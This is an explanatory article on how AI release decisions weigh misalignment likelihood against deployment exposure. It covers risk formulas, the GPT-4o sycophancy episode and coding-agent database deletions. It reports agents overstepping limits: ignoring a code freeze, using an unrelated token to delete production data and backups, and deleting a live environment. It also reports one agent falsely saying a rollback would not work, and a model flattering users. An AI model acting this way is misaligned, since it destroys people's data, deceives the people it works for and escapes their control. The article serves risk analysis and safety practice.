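# Misalignment likelihood and deployment exposure in AI release decisions

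## What a release decision weighs

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use an AI model, and for what. It involves judging how likely the model is to behave badly, such as by deceiving the person it works for or getting round a restriction, and how much it could affect if it did. The possible effect depends largely on which systems people have connected the model to, how many people use it, how much work it does and how closely anyone watches it. Developers tend to publish evidence on likelihood and possible effect together, so a reader can easily come away with an overall impression of "safe" or "risky" that doesn't answer either question.

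Suppose a bank uses a model as a chat assistant on its website, where it answers customers' questions and nothing further happens unless a person acts on a reply. The bank also runs the same model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and gives it write access to the customer database, the payment system and the staff's email. Very rarely, the model works around a rule that stands in the way of its task. The same behavior that produces a misleading paragraph on the website could result in several thousand transfers in the payment system.

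A model with the same weights (the numbers that training sets) can do more in some deployments than in others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a system with no means of sending email cannot use whatever skill it has at email, while a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate itself resources or raise its own privileges. The main objection to assessing misalignment likelihood separately from deployment exposure is that the model's behaviour may also change from one setting to another.

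### Terms

*Misalignment likelihood* is the chance that a model, in a stated setting, acts against what its developer or user intends, other than by mistake. An agent that misreads a date and books the wrong flight has made a mistake, while one that registers the spending limit and exceeds it anyway has acted against its user's intention. *Propensity* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, measured as a rate under stated conditions, such as three deceptive answers per thousand test conversations of a particular kind. A laboratory can measure propensities, but it usually wants to know the misalignment likelihood in a setting where the model has not yet run, so it always has to extrapolate from its measurements.

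A *dangerous capability* is something harmful that a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, usually refused to write harmful content, but users could get it to do so with a "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats the refusal. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) uses this case to distinguish what a system can do from what it is inclined to do, its *propensity*. *Hazard* covers both dangerous capability and propensity, without considering where the model will be deployed.

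*Exposure* is what a deployment puts within the model's reach. It includes the model's *affordances* (the tools, access and permissions it has in a given setting), the number of users, the volume of actions and the model's autonomy. *Safeguards* are measures outside the model's dispositions that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as requiring a clerk to approve large payments, monitoring an agent's commands before they run, or keeping a backup. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not a safeguard in this sense, because it changes the model's propensity.

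A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which risks it assesses and what it does when a threshold is reached. A *system card* is the document it publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards. A *risk report* assesses the overall risk from the models a developer has in use, including internally, and takes safeguards into account. A *release gate* is a condition a model must meet before its developer releases it or widens its use.

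Developers now tend to release models in steps. *Internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts before the public has any access and continues afterwards. Access then extends to selected partners, then to the general public through an app or a paid interface, and for some models to anyone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machines. The number of users grows with each step, but the model's permissions do not necessarily grow with it. An agent working inside the company may have access to source code and computing clusters that no customer's agent can reach, so internal deployment can combine few users with very high exposure. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that a system may already have dangerous affordances during training, and that the distinction between training and deployment matters only as an imperfect proxy for affordances.

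Downloadable weights are a special case because the developer cannot recall them, monitor how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, though nobody decided to release them. Sharkey and colleagues wanted an audit before every stage of a staged release, with evaluation researchers getting access before the public. On that view, each stage is a separate decision about a separate level of exposure, and nobody can judge whether a model is safe to release without specifying who will get access and what the model will be connected to.

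### Where the distinction comes from

Disaster planners have long used a similar distinction. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* distinguishes this from hazard, a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, and from vulnerability, whatever makes a community more susceptible to that harm. A large earthquake is the same hazard under an empty desert as under a city, but only the city has people and buildings exposed to it, and the damage there depends on how well the houses were built.

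Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied this vocabulary to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, with the equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. They call the equation notional, since the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Of their examples, a data leak through an outside vendor is the closest to a decision about an AI agent. A company can choose more trustworthy vendors (less hazard), keep vendors out of the rooms that hold sensitive data (less exposure), or encrypt the data so that a leak reveals nothing (less vulnerability). For an agent, the counterparts are a better-behaved model, narrower permissions and stronger safeguards. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the same three terms, plus "response", for harms such as discrimination.

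Sources define hazard and risk differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines hazards as model capabilities, which fits the capability tests that leading developers run but excludes a model's inclinations. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based, does not treat exposure separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that the guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Exposure affects both, so anyone who works with only those two numbers has to remember that they depend on it.

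Car makers do give it a separate place. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, rates each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure there means the probability of being in the driving situation where the fault matters, and controllability means the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety agency, works through adaptive cruise control on a curved motorway exit. The radar may lose the car ahead on a tight bend, and the result could be a rear-end collision at the top severity rating, S3. But drivers are seldom on such a ramp with cruise control engaged, and the tables assume that they can easily take over. The combined rating comes out as "QM", a level that carries no special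 safety requirements. (The standard takes the worst driving situation for the final rating, so the hazard might end up higher.)

Van Eikema Hommes doubted the evidence behind that kind of downgrade. The 2016 report recommends rating by severity alone wherever no statistically valid probability exists, which amounts to assuming that the bad event will happen. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, already works that way. The US military's system-safety standard combines severity with a measure of how much autonomy and authority the software has, which is close to exposure in the AI sense. Under the severity-only rule, an AI developer would assume that the model will misbehave and base the release decision only on its reach and safeguards. Hardly any useful agent would pass, but applying the rule shows how much of a decision depends on the model's good behaviour.

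Some AI developers score risk similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose framework multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score each hazard from 1 to 64.

The framework closest to release decisions comes from Sharkey and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, which published it in 2023. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains that controlling AI systems' effects on the world means acting on the chain of causes that leads to them. In that chain, a system's behaviour is determined jointly by its capabilities, its propensities and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The framework also distinguishes three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances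 it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after acquiring more affordances. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could reach a calculator, so this addition is within its reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal", because a developer can increase either without changing the other, and they recommend more auditing as either increases.

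### A working formula

A simple product puts the pieces together:

expected harm = N × p × h × u

N is the number of consequential actions, meaning actions that could do damage if the model took them with the wrong aim, and p is the chance that any one of them is misaligned. The average harm from a misaligned action before safeguards is h, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards do not prevent, so u is 1 when there are no safeguards.

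The four letters do not correspond one to one with the terms. Propensity goes into p and volume into N, but h depends on both permissions and dangerous capability, since an agent that can write working attack code will do more damage with a given login than one that cannot. Other factorisations are possible, such as the one that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used in August 2026. All of them are accounting conventions. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for tracking AI risk over time, divides a system's risk among datasets, hardware and models, and warns that this division does not imply causal independence. It also leaves deployment context out of its three main terms, to be added where needed, although in many decisions that would be the largest term.

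In this invented example, neither model has safeguards, so u = 1. Model A takes a misaligned action once in 10,000 consequential actions. It performs a million of them, and each misaligned one costs $100 on average, so we expect 100 misaligned actions and $10,000 of harm. Model B's misalignment rate is a tenth of Model A's, at one in 100,000. But its developer has deployed it to perform 50 million consequential actions, in settings where a misaligned one costs $10,000 on average. We therefore expect 500 misaligned actions and $5 million of harm from Model B, 500 times the harm from Model A.

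Swapping the deployments shows where the difference comes from:

| Invented figures | Narrow deployment: 1 million actions, $100 per misaligned action | Wide deployment: 50 million actions, $10,000 per misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (1 in 10,000) | $10,000 | $50 million |
| Model B (1 in 100,000) | $1,000 | $5 million |

In either deployment, B's expected harm is a tenth of A's. Moving either model from the narrow deployment to the wide one multiplies the expected harm by 5,000. To reduce the expected harm of B's wide deployment to $10,000, its developer would need a misalignment rate of one in 50 million, safeguards that stop 99.8% of the harm, or a combination of the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines." A model that behaves as intended 99.99% of the time has four nines, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Model A has four nines and B has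 five, but B would need nearly eight to reach $10,000 without added safeguards.

An average in dollars is a poor guide where a single event would be intolerable, such as the release of a pathogen or the permanent loss of a company's records. What matters there is the chance of at least one event. If each action carries the same chance p, and the actions are independent of one another, that chance is

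1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N actions go well. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one event rises from about 1% after 10,000 actions to about 63% after a million, even though p stays the same.

Independence is a strong assumption for software that runs as thousands of identical copies. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of carrying a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 actions, and that without the flaw it never fails. The average failure rate is still one in a million, and the expected number of failures over a million actions is still one. But the chance of any failure is now about 1%, rather than the 63% the formula gives, and if the model is flawed, it will fail about a hundred times. Expected harm is the same in both cases, as long as each failure does the same harm. A developer deciding whether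 to release would want to know which situation it was in, because a flaw that recurs a hundred times gives far more opportunity to notice it and shut the model down than a single catastrophic event does.

The probability p also varies between requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability pᵢ of producing a bad output and compute the chance of at least one as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) over all queries. Much of the risk tends to sit in the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test will usually miss. To estimate that risk, they scored each test query by sampling outputs repeatedly or computing output probabilities directly, then fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to deployment scale. In tests of misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true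 risk 86% of the time. That accuracy is useful for a release decision, but an error of a factor of ten would be as large as the whole difference between models A and B. The method also assumes that deployment queries will be of the same kinds as the test queries.

### Three errors

A common error when people confuse the two questions is to treat a good behaviour score as permission to widen access. In the formula, the score is an estimate of p, but widening access raises N and usually h. In the invented example, a tenfold improvement in p offsets a tenfold increase in the other factors combined, but the developer increased them 5,000-fold. A good score can count in favour of release, provided someone works out how much extra exposure it offsets.

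The score also comes from a particular set-up and from far fewer queries than the model will receive once deployed. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models at billions a day. In the slides *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (2012), Van Eikema Hommes warned car makers that the safety of a part depends on the specific system around it, although suppliers would like one safety rating for a part they sell to many manufacturers. The same applies to a model. Its system card describes how it behaved in the developer's tests, which may never have covered what happens when a customer connects it to a payment system.

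The converse error is to treat narrow access as proof of good behaviour. The bank's chat assistant has never deleted a customer record, but it has never been able to. Similarly, the cruise-control radar's low risk rating does not mean that it handles tight bends well. The rating reflects how rarely drivers are on such bends and how easily they are thought to recover. Narrow access is a good reason to release a model narrowly. A problem arises when the model keeps its "low risk" label as its access grows, even though nobody measured its behaviour because it hardly mattered at the time.

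Access can also grow without a formal decision, such as when a customer adds a tool or a thief copies the weights. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the possibility that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. A developer that relies on narrow access therefore has to consider what further access the model could gain, as well as what it has now.

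The remaining error is to infer a low incident rate from an absence of incidents at low exposure. Suppose a few partners run an agent through 3,000 consequential actions and report no incidents. Surgeons face the same problem with a new operation that has caused no deaths so far, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If no event occurs in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30. If p is the probability of an event in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

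For the partners' trial, the limit is one in 1,000, ten times model A's. If the developer now let the agent take 50 million actions, its clean record would be compatible with as many as 50,000 misaligned ones. The true number could also be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit on the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

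The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claimed rate. A rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean actions. A rate of one in 50 million, which would reduce the expected loss from model B's wide deployment to $10,000, requires 150 million, three times the number of actions in the deployment itself. A test programme is unlikely to establish that rate before release. The developer would have to get most of the reduction from safeguards or smaller stakes per action, or else widen access slowly and collect the evidence during deployment.

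Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes that trials are independent, that they take place under the conditions that will apply later, and that someone would have noticed an event. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, point out that studies which look carefully for side effects report more of them than studies which wait for patients to complain. Similarly, partners who run an agent without reading its logs are likely to report fewer problems than partners who read them.

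Counting the trials is also difficult. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic figure counted tasks with up to thirty attempts at each, and a Google report on Gemini allowed between five and thirty attempts depending on difficulty. None of those counts can simply go into the formula as n. A "0%" with no denominator supports no bound. More elaborate statistics do not remove the difficulty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, warns that these limits can shift substantially when the assumptions behind them change.

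The rule of three also covers only an event that somebody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound the chance of meeting a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. The paper tests its bound on recorded sessions of AI agents. A second model identified the concrete failures, and a failure counted as unseen if its category had not appeared before. The bound was tighter than the standard statistical alternatives and stayed valid however long testing went on, though according to the paper the experiment does not closely match how developers test before release. A change of permissions is the harder case for release decisions, because an agent that gets write access for the first time can fail in ways that no chat log could have contained.

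## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a mild fault with very wide reach

Exposure can be very high even when a model has almost no permissions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It had no new tools and could do little except talk, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

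### How the update shipped

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the mechanism. Late in training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals (whether they are correct, whether they are safe, whether users like them), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

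The new version did well on most of the usual checks. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before any user sees it, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it, and nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style.

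OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experienced people felt uneasy about it. The company released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they fixed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

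The sycophancy was misalignment by OpenAI's own standard, because the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discourages it. It is harder to say whether the model acted against its users' intentions, since many of them liked its answers. OpenAI had no estimate of how often the model would flatter someone in a harmful way, and based its release decision on users' general approval instead. It also expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it proactively, but the size of the change had no bearing on how many people would use the model.

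### Why the release gate missed it

At the time, the checks that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI tested separately for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. It also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

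A release gate that tests for dangerous capabilities could not have caught this fault, however strict its thresholds, because flattery takes no special skill. The previous GPT-4o could already flatter people, and the update made it do so more often. A reviewer who read a single reply praising a weak business plan would have seen no reason to block the launch.

The more serious harm tends to build up over many replies and in relatively few people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others lose sleep or withdraw from human contact even though no single message is overtly unsafe. The average harm per reply, h in the working formula, is tiny, but it includes a great many harmless replies and a few conversations that may go very badly.

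A small A/B test is badly suited to finding those conversations. In a test of 10,000 people, going by the shares that OpenAI published later that year, about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week and about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania. Everyone else's ratings would far outnumber theirs.

Users also rate sycophantic answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong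 conclusion.

OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up reactions, so people exposed to earlier versions helped shape the next version's propensities. This makes it hard to separate the model's behaviour cleanly from its reach. Memory, a product feature, also made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Tests without memory or returning users would therefore have measured a somewhat different system from the one people used.

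After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early in an optional "alpha" phase. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Most of these changes improve the measurement of behaviour. OpenAI did conclude that no launch is "small", but it responded with a promise about communication and did not require stronger evidence for an update that would reach everyone at once.

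### How many people were within reach

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations show signs of three kinds of distress. These figures give a sense of how many users in distress such an update can reach. OpenAI's paper gives no total number of users, but Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week. The table applies the shares to that total and to April's 500 million, assuming the shares were the same then.

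| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 500 million users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added up, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. They are shares of people, but the German technology site heise, in its article *ChatGPT*, treated the 0.15% as a share of conversations. The two quantities differ because one person may have dozens of conversations a week.

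All three estimates are rough. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is wrong 1% of the time, it will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, and warns that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably.

Above all, these figures count users in a certain condition and don't measure how often the model failed them. Someone who mentions a suicide plan counts towards the 0.15% whether ChatGPT replies kindly with a crisis line number or replies terribly. Many of these people would presumably have been in distress even without ChatGPT.

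OpenAI separately reported automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, which compared the latest GPT-5 (the successor to GPT-4o) with the August version. The share of conversations in which the model responded as intended rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% for other mental health emergencies, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

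The 9% failure rate on suicide can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad response each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it reported only that responses that fell short had dropped by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. We therefore know roughly how many vulnerable people the model reaches, but not how often it responds badly to them. The standard still has to be demanding because there are so many users. If the model responded badly to just 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week.

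### What courts and studies have established

OpenAI admitted the fault, but that doesn't establish whether sycophantic replies have injured anyone. Most of the legal claims also extend well beyond the few days in April. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law Project, a group that represents plaintiffs, describes the coordinated California suits as claims that GPT-4o is a defective product.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him deeper into hopelessness and given him information about methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). A California court had coordinated twelve cases by February 2026 (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability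 Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026). By December 1 there were 33, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI on October 14, following one from Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

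These are all allegations, and the rulings so far have been procedural. The ruling most easily mistaken for a finding came in April 2026, when a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, in The Answer San Diego, reports that the question was whether the family could bring that suit alongside another in state court. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions.

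Research has established more about the mild effects than about the severe ones. In the *Science* version of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Because the experiments compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic models, they are good evidence that sycophancy causes the effect in ordinary people. But they measured what people said they would do about everyday disputes, which is very different from measuring psychosis.

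The evidence for severe harm consists largely of case reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health problems linked to chatbots. Raters judged that delusions were present in 55% of them and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 32%. About a third of the people had a previous mental illness. People came forward because something had gone wrong, so these percentages don't measure how common such harm is among users. Causation is also hard to establish in a single patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

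*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism for this harm. It simulates a perfectly rational user, who updates beliefs correctly on the evidence, talking to a chatbot that tends to supply confirming evidence. Even this user can become confident of something false. This result makes it harder to dismiss the reported cases as mere gullibility, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are. It seems fair to believe that sycophancy seriously harms some people, but there is very little basis for estimating the rate, let alone how much the April update added to it.

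### The case for releasing widely anyway

Wide reach multiplies benefits as well as harms, but the working formula counts only harm, so on its own it makes every popular product look bad. If an update gives 500 million people slightly better answers, holding it back denies them a real benefit, and some of the people in the table may be getting support from ChatGPT that they would not get elsewhere. This is a good argument for offering ChatGPT at all, but a weaker defence of the April decision, because users already had the previous version. A delay would only have kept them on that version while OpenAI looked into the testers' doubts.

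A better argument is that no amount of laboratory testing would have found everything, and that users exposed this fault in a weekend. OpenAI says real-world use helps it spot problems with subtle changes in tone or style. It also learned how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Exposure had grown because ChatGPT had more users and because they were asking it more personal questions. The company could hardly have discovered the second change without users.

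But a staged rollout is useful only if the stages last long enough and the developer measures the right thing. The A/B test was one such stage, and its result was misleading. OpenAI then released the update to all its users in about a day. If it had stopped at 1% of users for the weekend, 5 million people would have had the update instead of 500 million. Going by the October shares, about 7,500 of them would have been showing signs of suicidal planning, instead of 750,000. Five million users would very likely have complained enough to reveal the problem. The opt-in alpha phase is safer still in one respect, because its users know they are testing, but volunteers who enjoy trying new models may not resemble the people most at risk.

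The fault was also detected quickly partly because it was blatant. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users found the flattery so excessive that the model was unusable. A milder version, which pleased people in the moment and harmed them over months, could have passed through every stage unnoticed. It would also have been harder to withdraw. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model complained so loudly that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

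## Coding agents that damaged live systems: the role of permissions

A coding agent usually works for one person or team at a time, unlike GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the damage it can do depends on which logins and commands it can use. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the live databases of two small companies. In December 2025, another agent interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. After the press reported it, people argued about whether to blame the agent or the person who gave it access.

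### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

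The agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped the live production database, which contained 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. A model's account of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it, so the instructions and commands are a better guide.

The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but adds that it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may not have known. The deletion is harder to excuse as a mistake, because the agent acted against a plain instruction unless it had lost track of the freeze in a very long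 session.

The agent's permissions made the deletion possible. The app used one database for both development and live use, so an agent that could change development data could also change live data. SaaStr asks whether this was "our fault", since nobody there had imagined that the two shared a database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit's architecture could not enforce it.

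Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Within 72 hours, he had announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, and agent access to Replit's documentation. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them.

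Almost all of these repairs reduce exposure or make damage easier to undo. Neither Replit nor SaaStr reported how often the agent disobeyed explicit instructions, but Replit could cut off the agent's access to live data without knowing that rate. This is much of why such repairs are attractive.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The best documented case of 2026 is the deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, which quote the same command. For the Amazon case, the only sources are anonymous employees and a denial from the company.

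*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post-mortem by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an April 24 incident involving an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a login that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. That required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent a single request, which in nine seconds deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

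The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Part of the model's behaviour was a mistake. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But nobody had asked it to delete anything, or to use a token it found elsewhere. Crane says the agent broke its safety rules, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive "git" commands, which act on a project's code history, and does not mention storage volumes. A careful human contractor would still have asked before deleting one.

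Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the easiest way to set one up gave it more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API.

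Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, on first hearing of the deletion, wrote that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this." Railway runs these evals, which test how a model behaves, on its own built-in agent. But PocketOS was using a different agent, and the interface would carry out any deletion request with a valid token.

### Kiro and the argument over blame

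In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that shows customers their cloud costs went down for 13 hours. Employees said the company treated such tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

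Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo responded that an AI agent had made the error, even though a person could have made it too.

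Both sides can be right, because each cause was necessary for the harm. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had been set up properly, and the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less drastic fix. The working formula multiplies the chance of a bad action by the damage it can do, so reducing either to zero removes the harm. The formula does not show which factor to blame, so calling the incident "AI error" or "user error" is a claim about which factor somebody should have changed.

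Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that permissions mattered, but not that the agent's choice was irrelevant. A script with the same excessive permissions deletes an environment only if somebody wrote the deletion into it, whereas an agent can decide to delete it on its own. To show that AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers with the same access choose to delete things. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

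Labelling an incident "user error" also affects what the company does next. Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which are sensible responses to user error. But a prospective Kiro customer can't learn from these measures how readily the agent deletes things. Kiro may have shown bad judgement rather than misalignment, since the engineers had authorised it to make changes and no one has reported that it disobeyed an instruction.

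### Which repair would have worked

| Repair | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-behaved model | Yes, if it had obeyed the freeze | Yes, if it had asked before deleting | Yes, if it had chosen a less drastic fix |
| Separate test environment | Yes | No: one existed, and the token reached past it | Doubtful, since the task was on a live system |
| Narrower credentials | Yes, with read-only access to live data | Yes, if the token could only manage web addresses | Yes, on Amazon's account |
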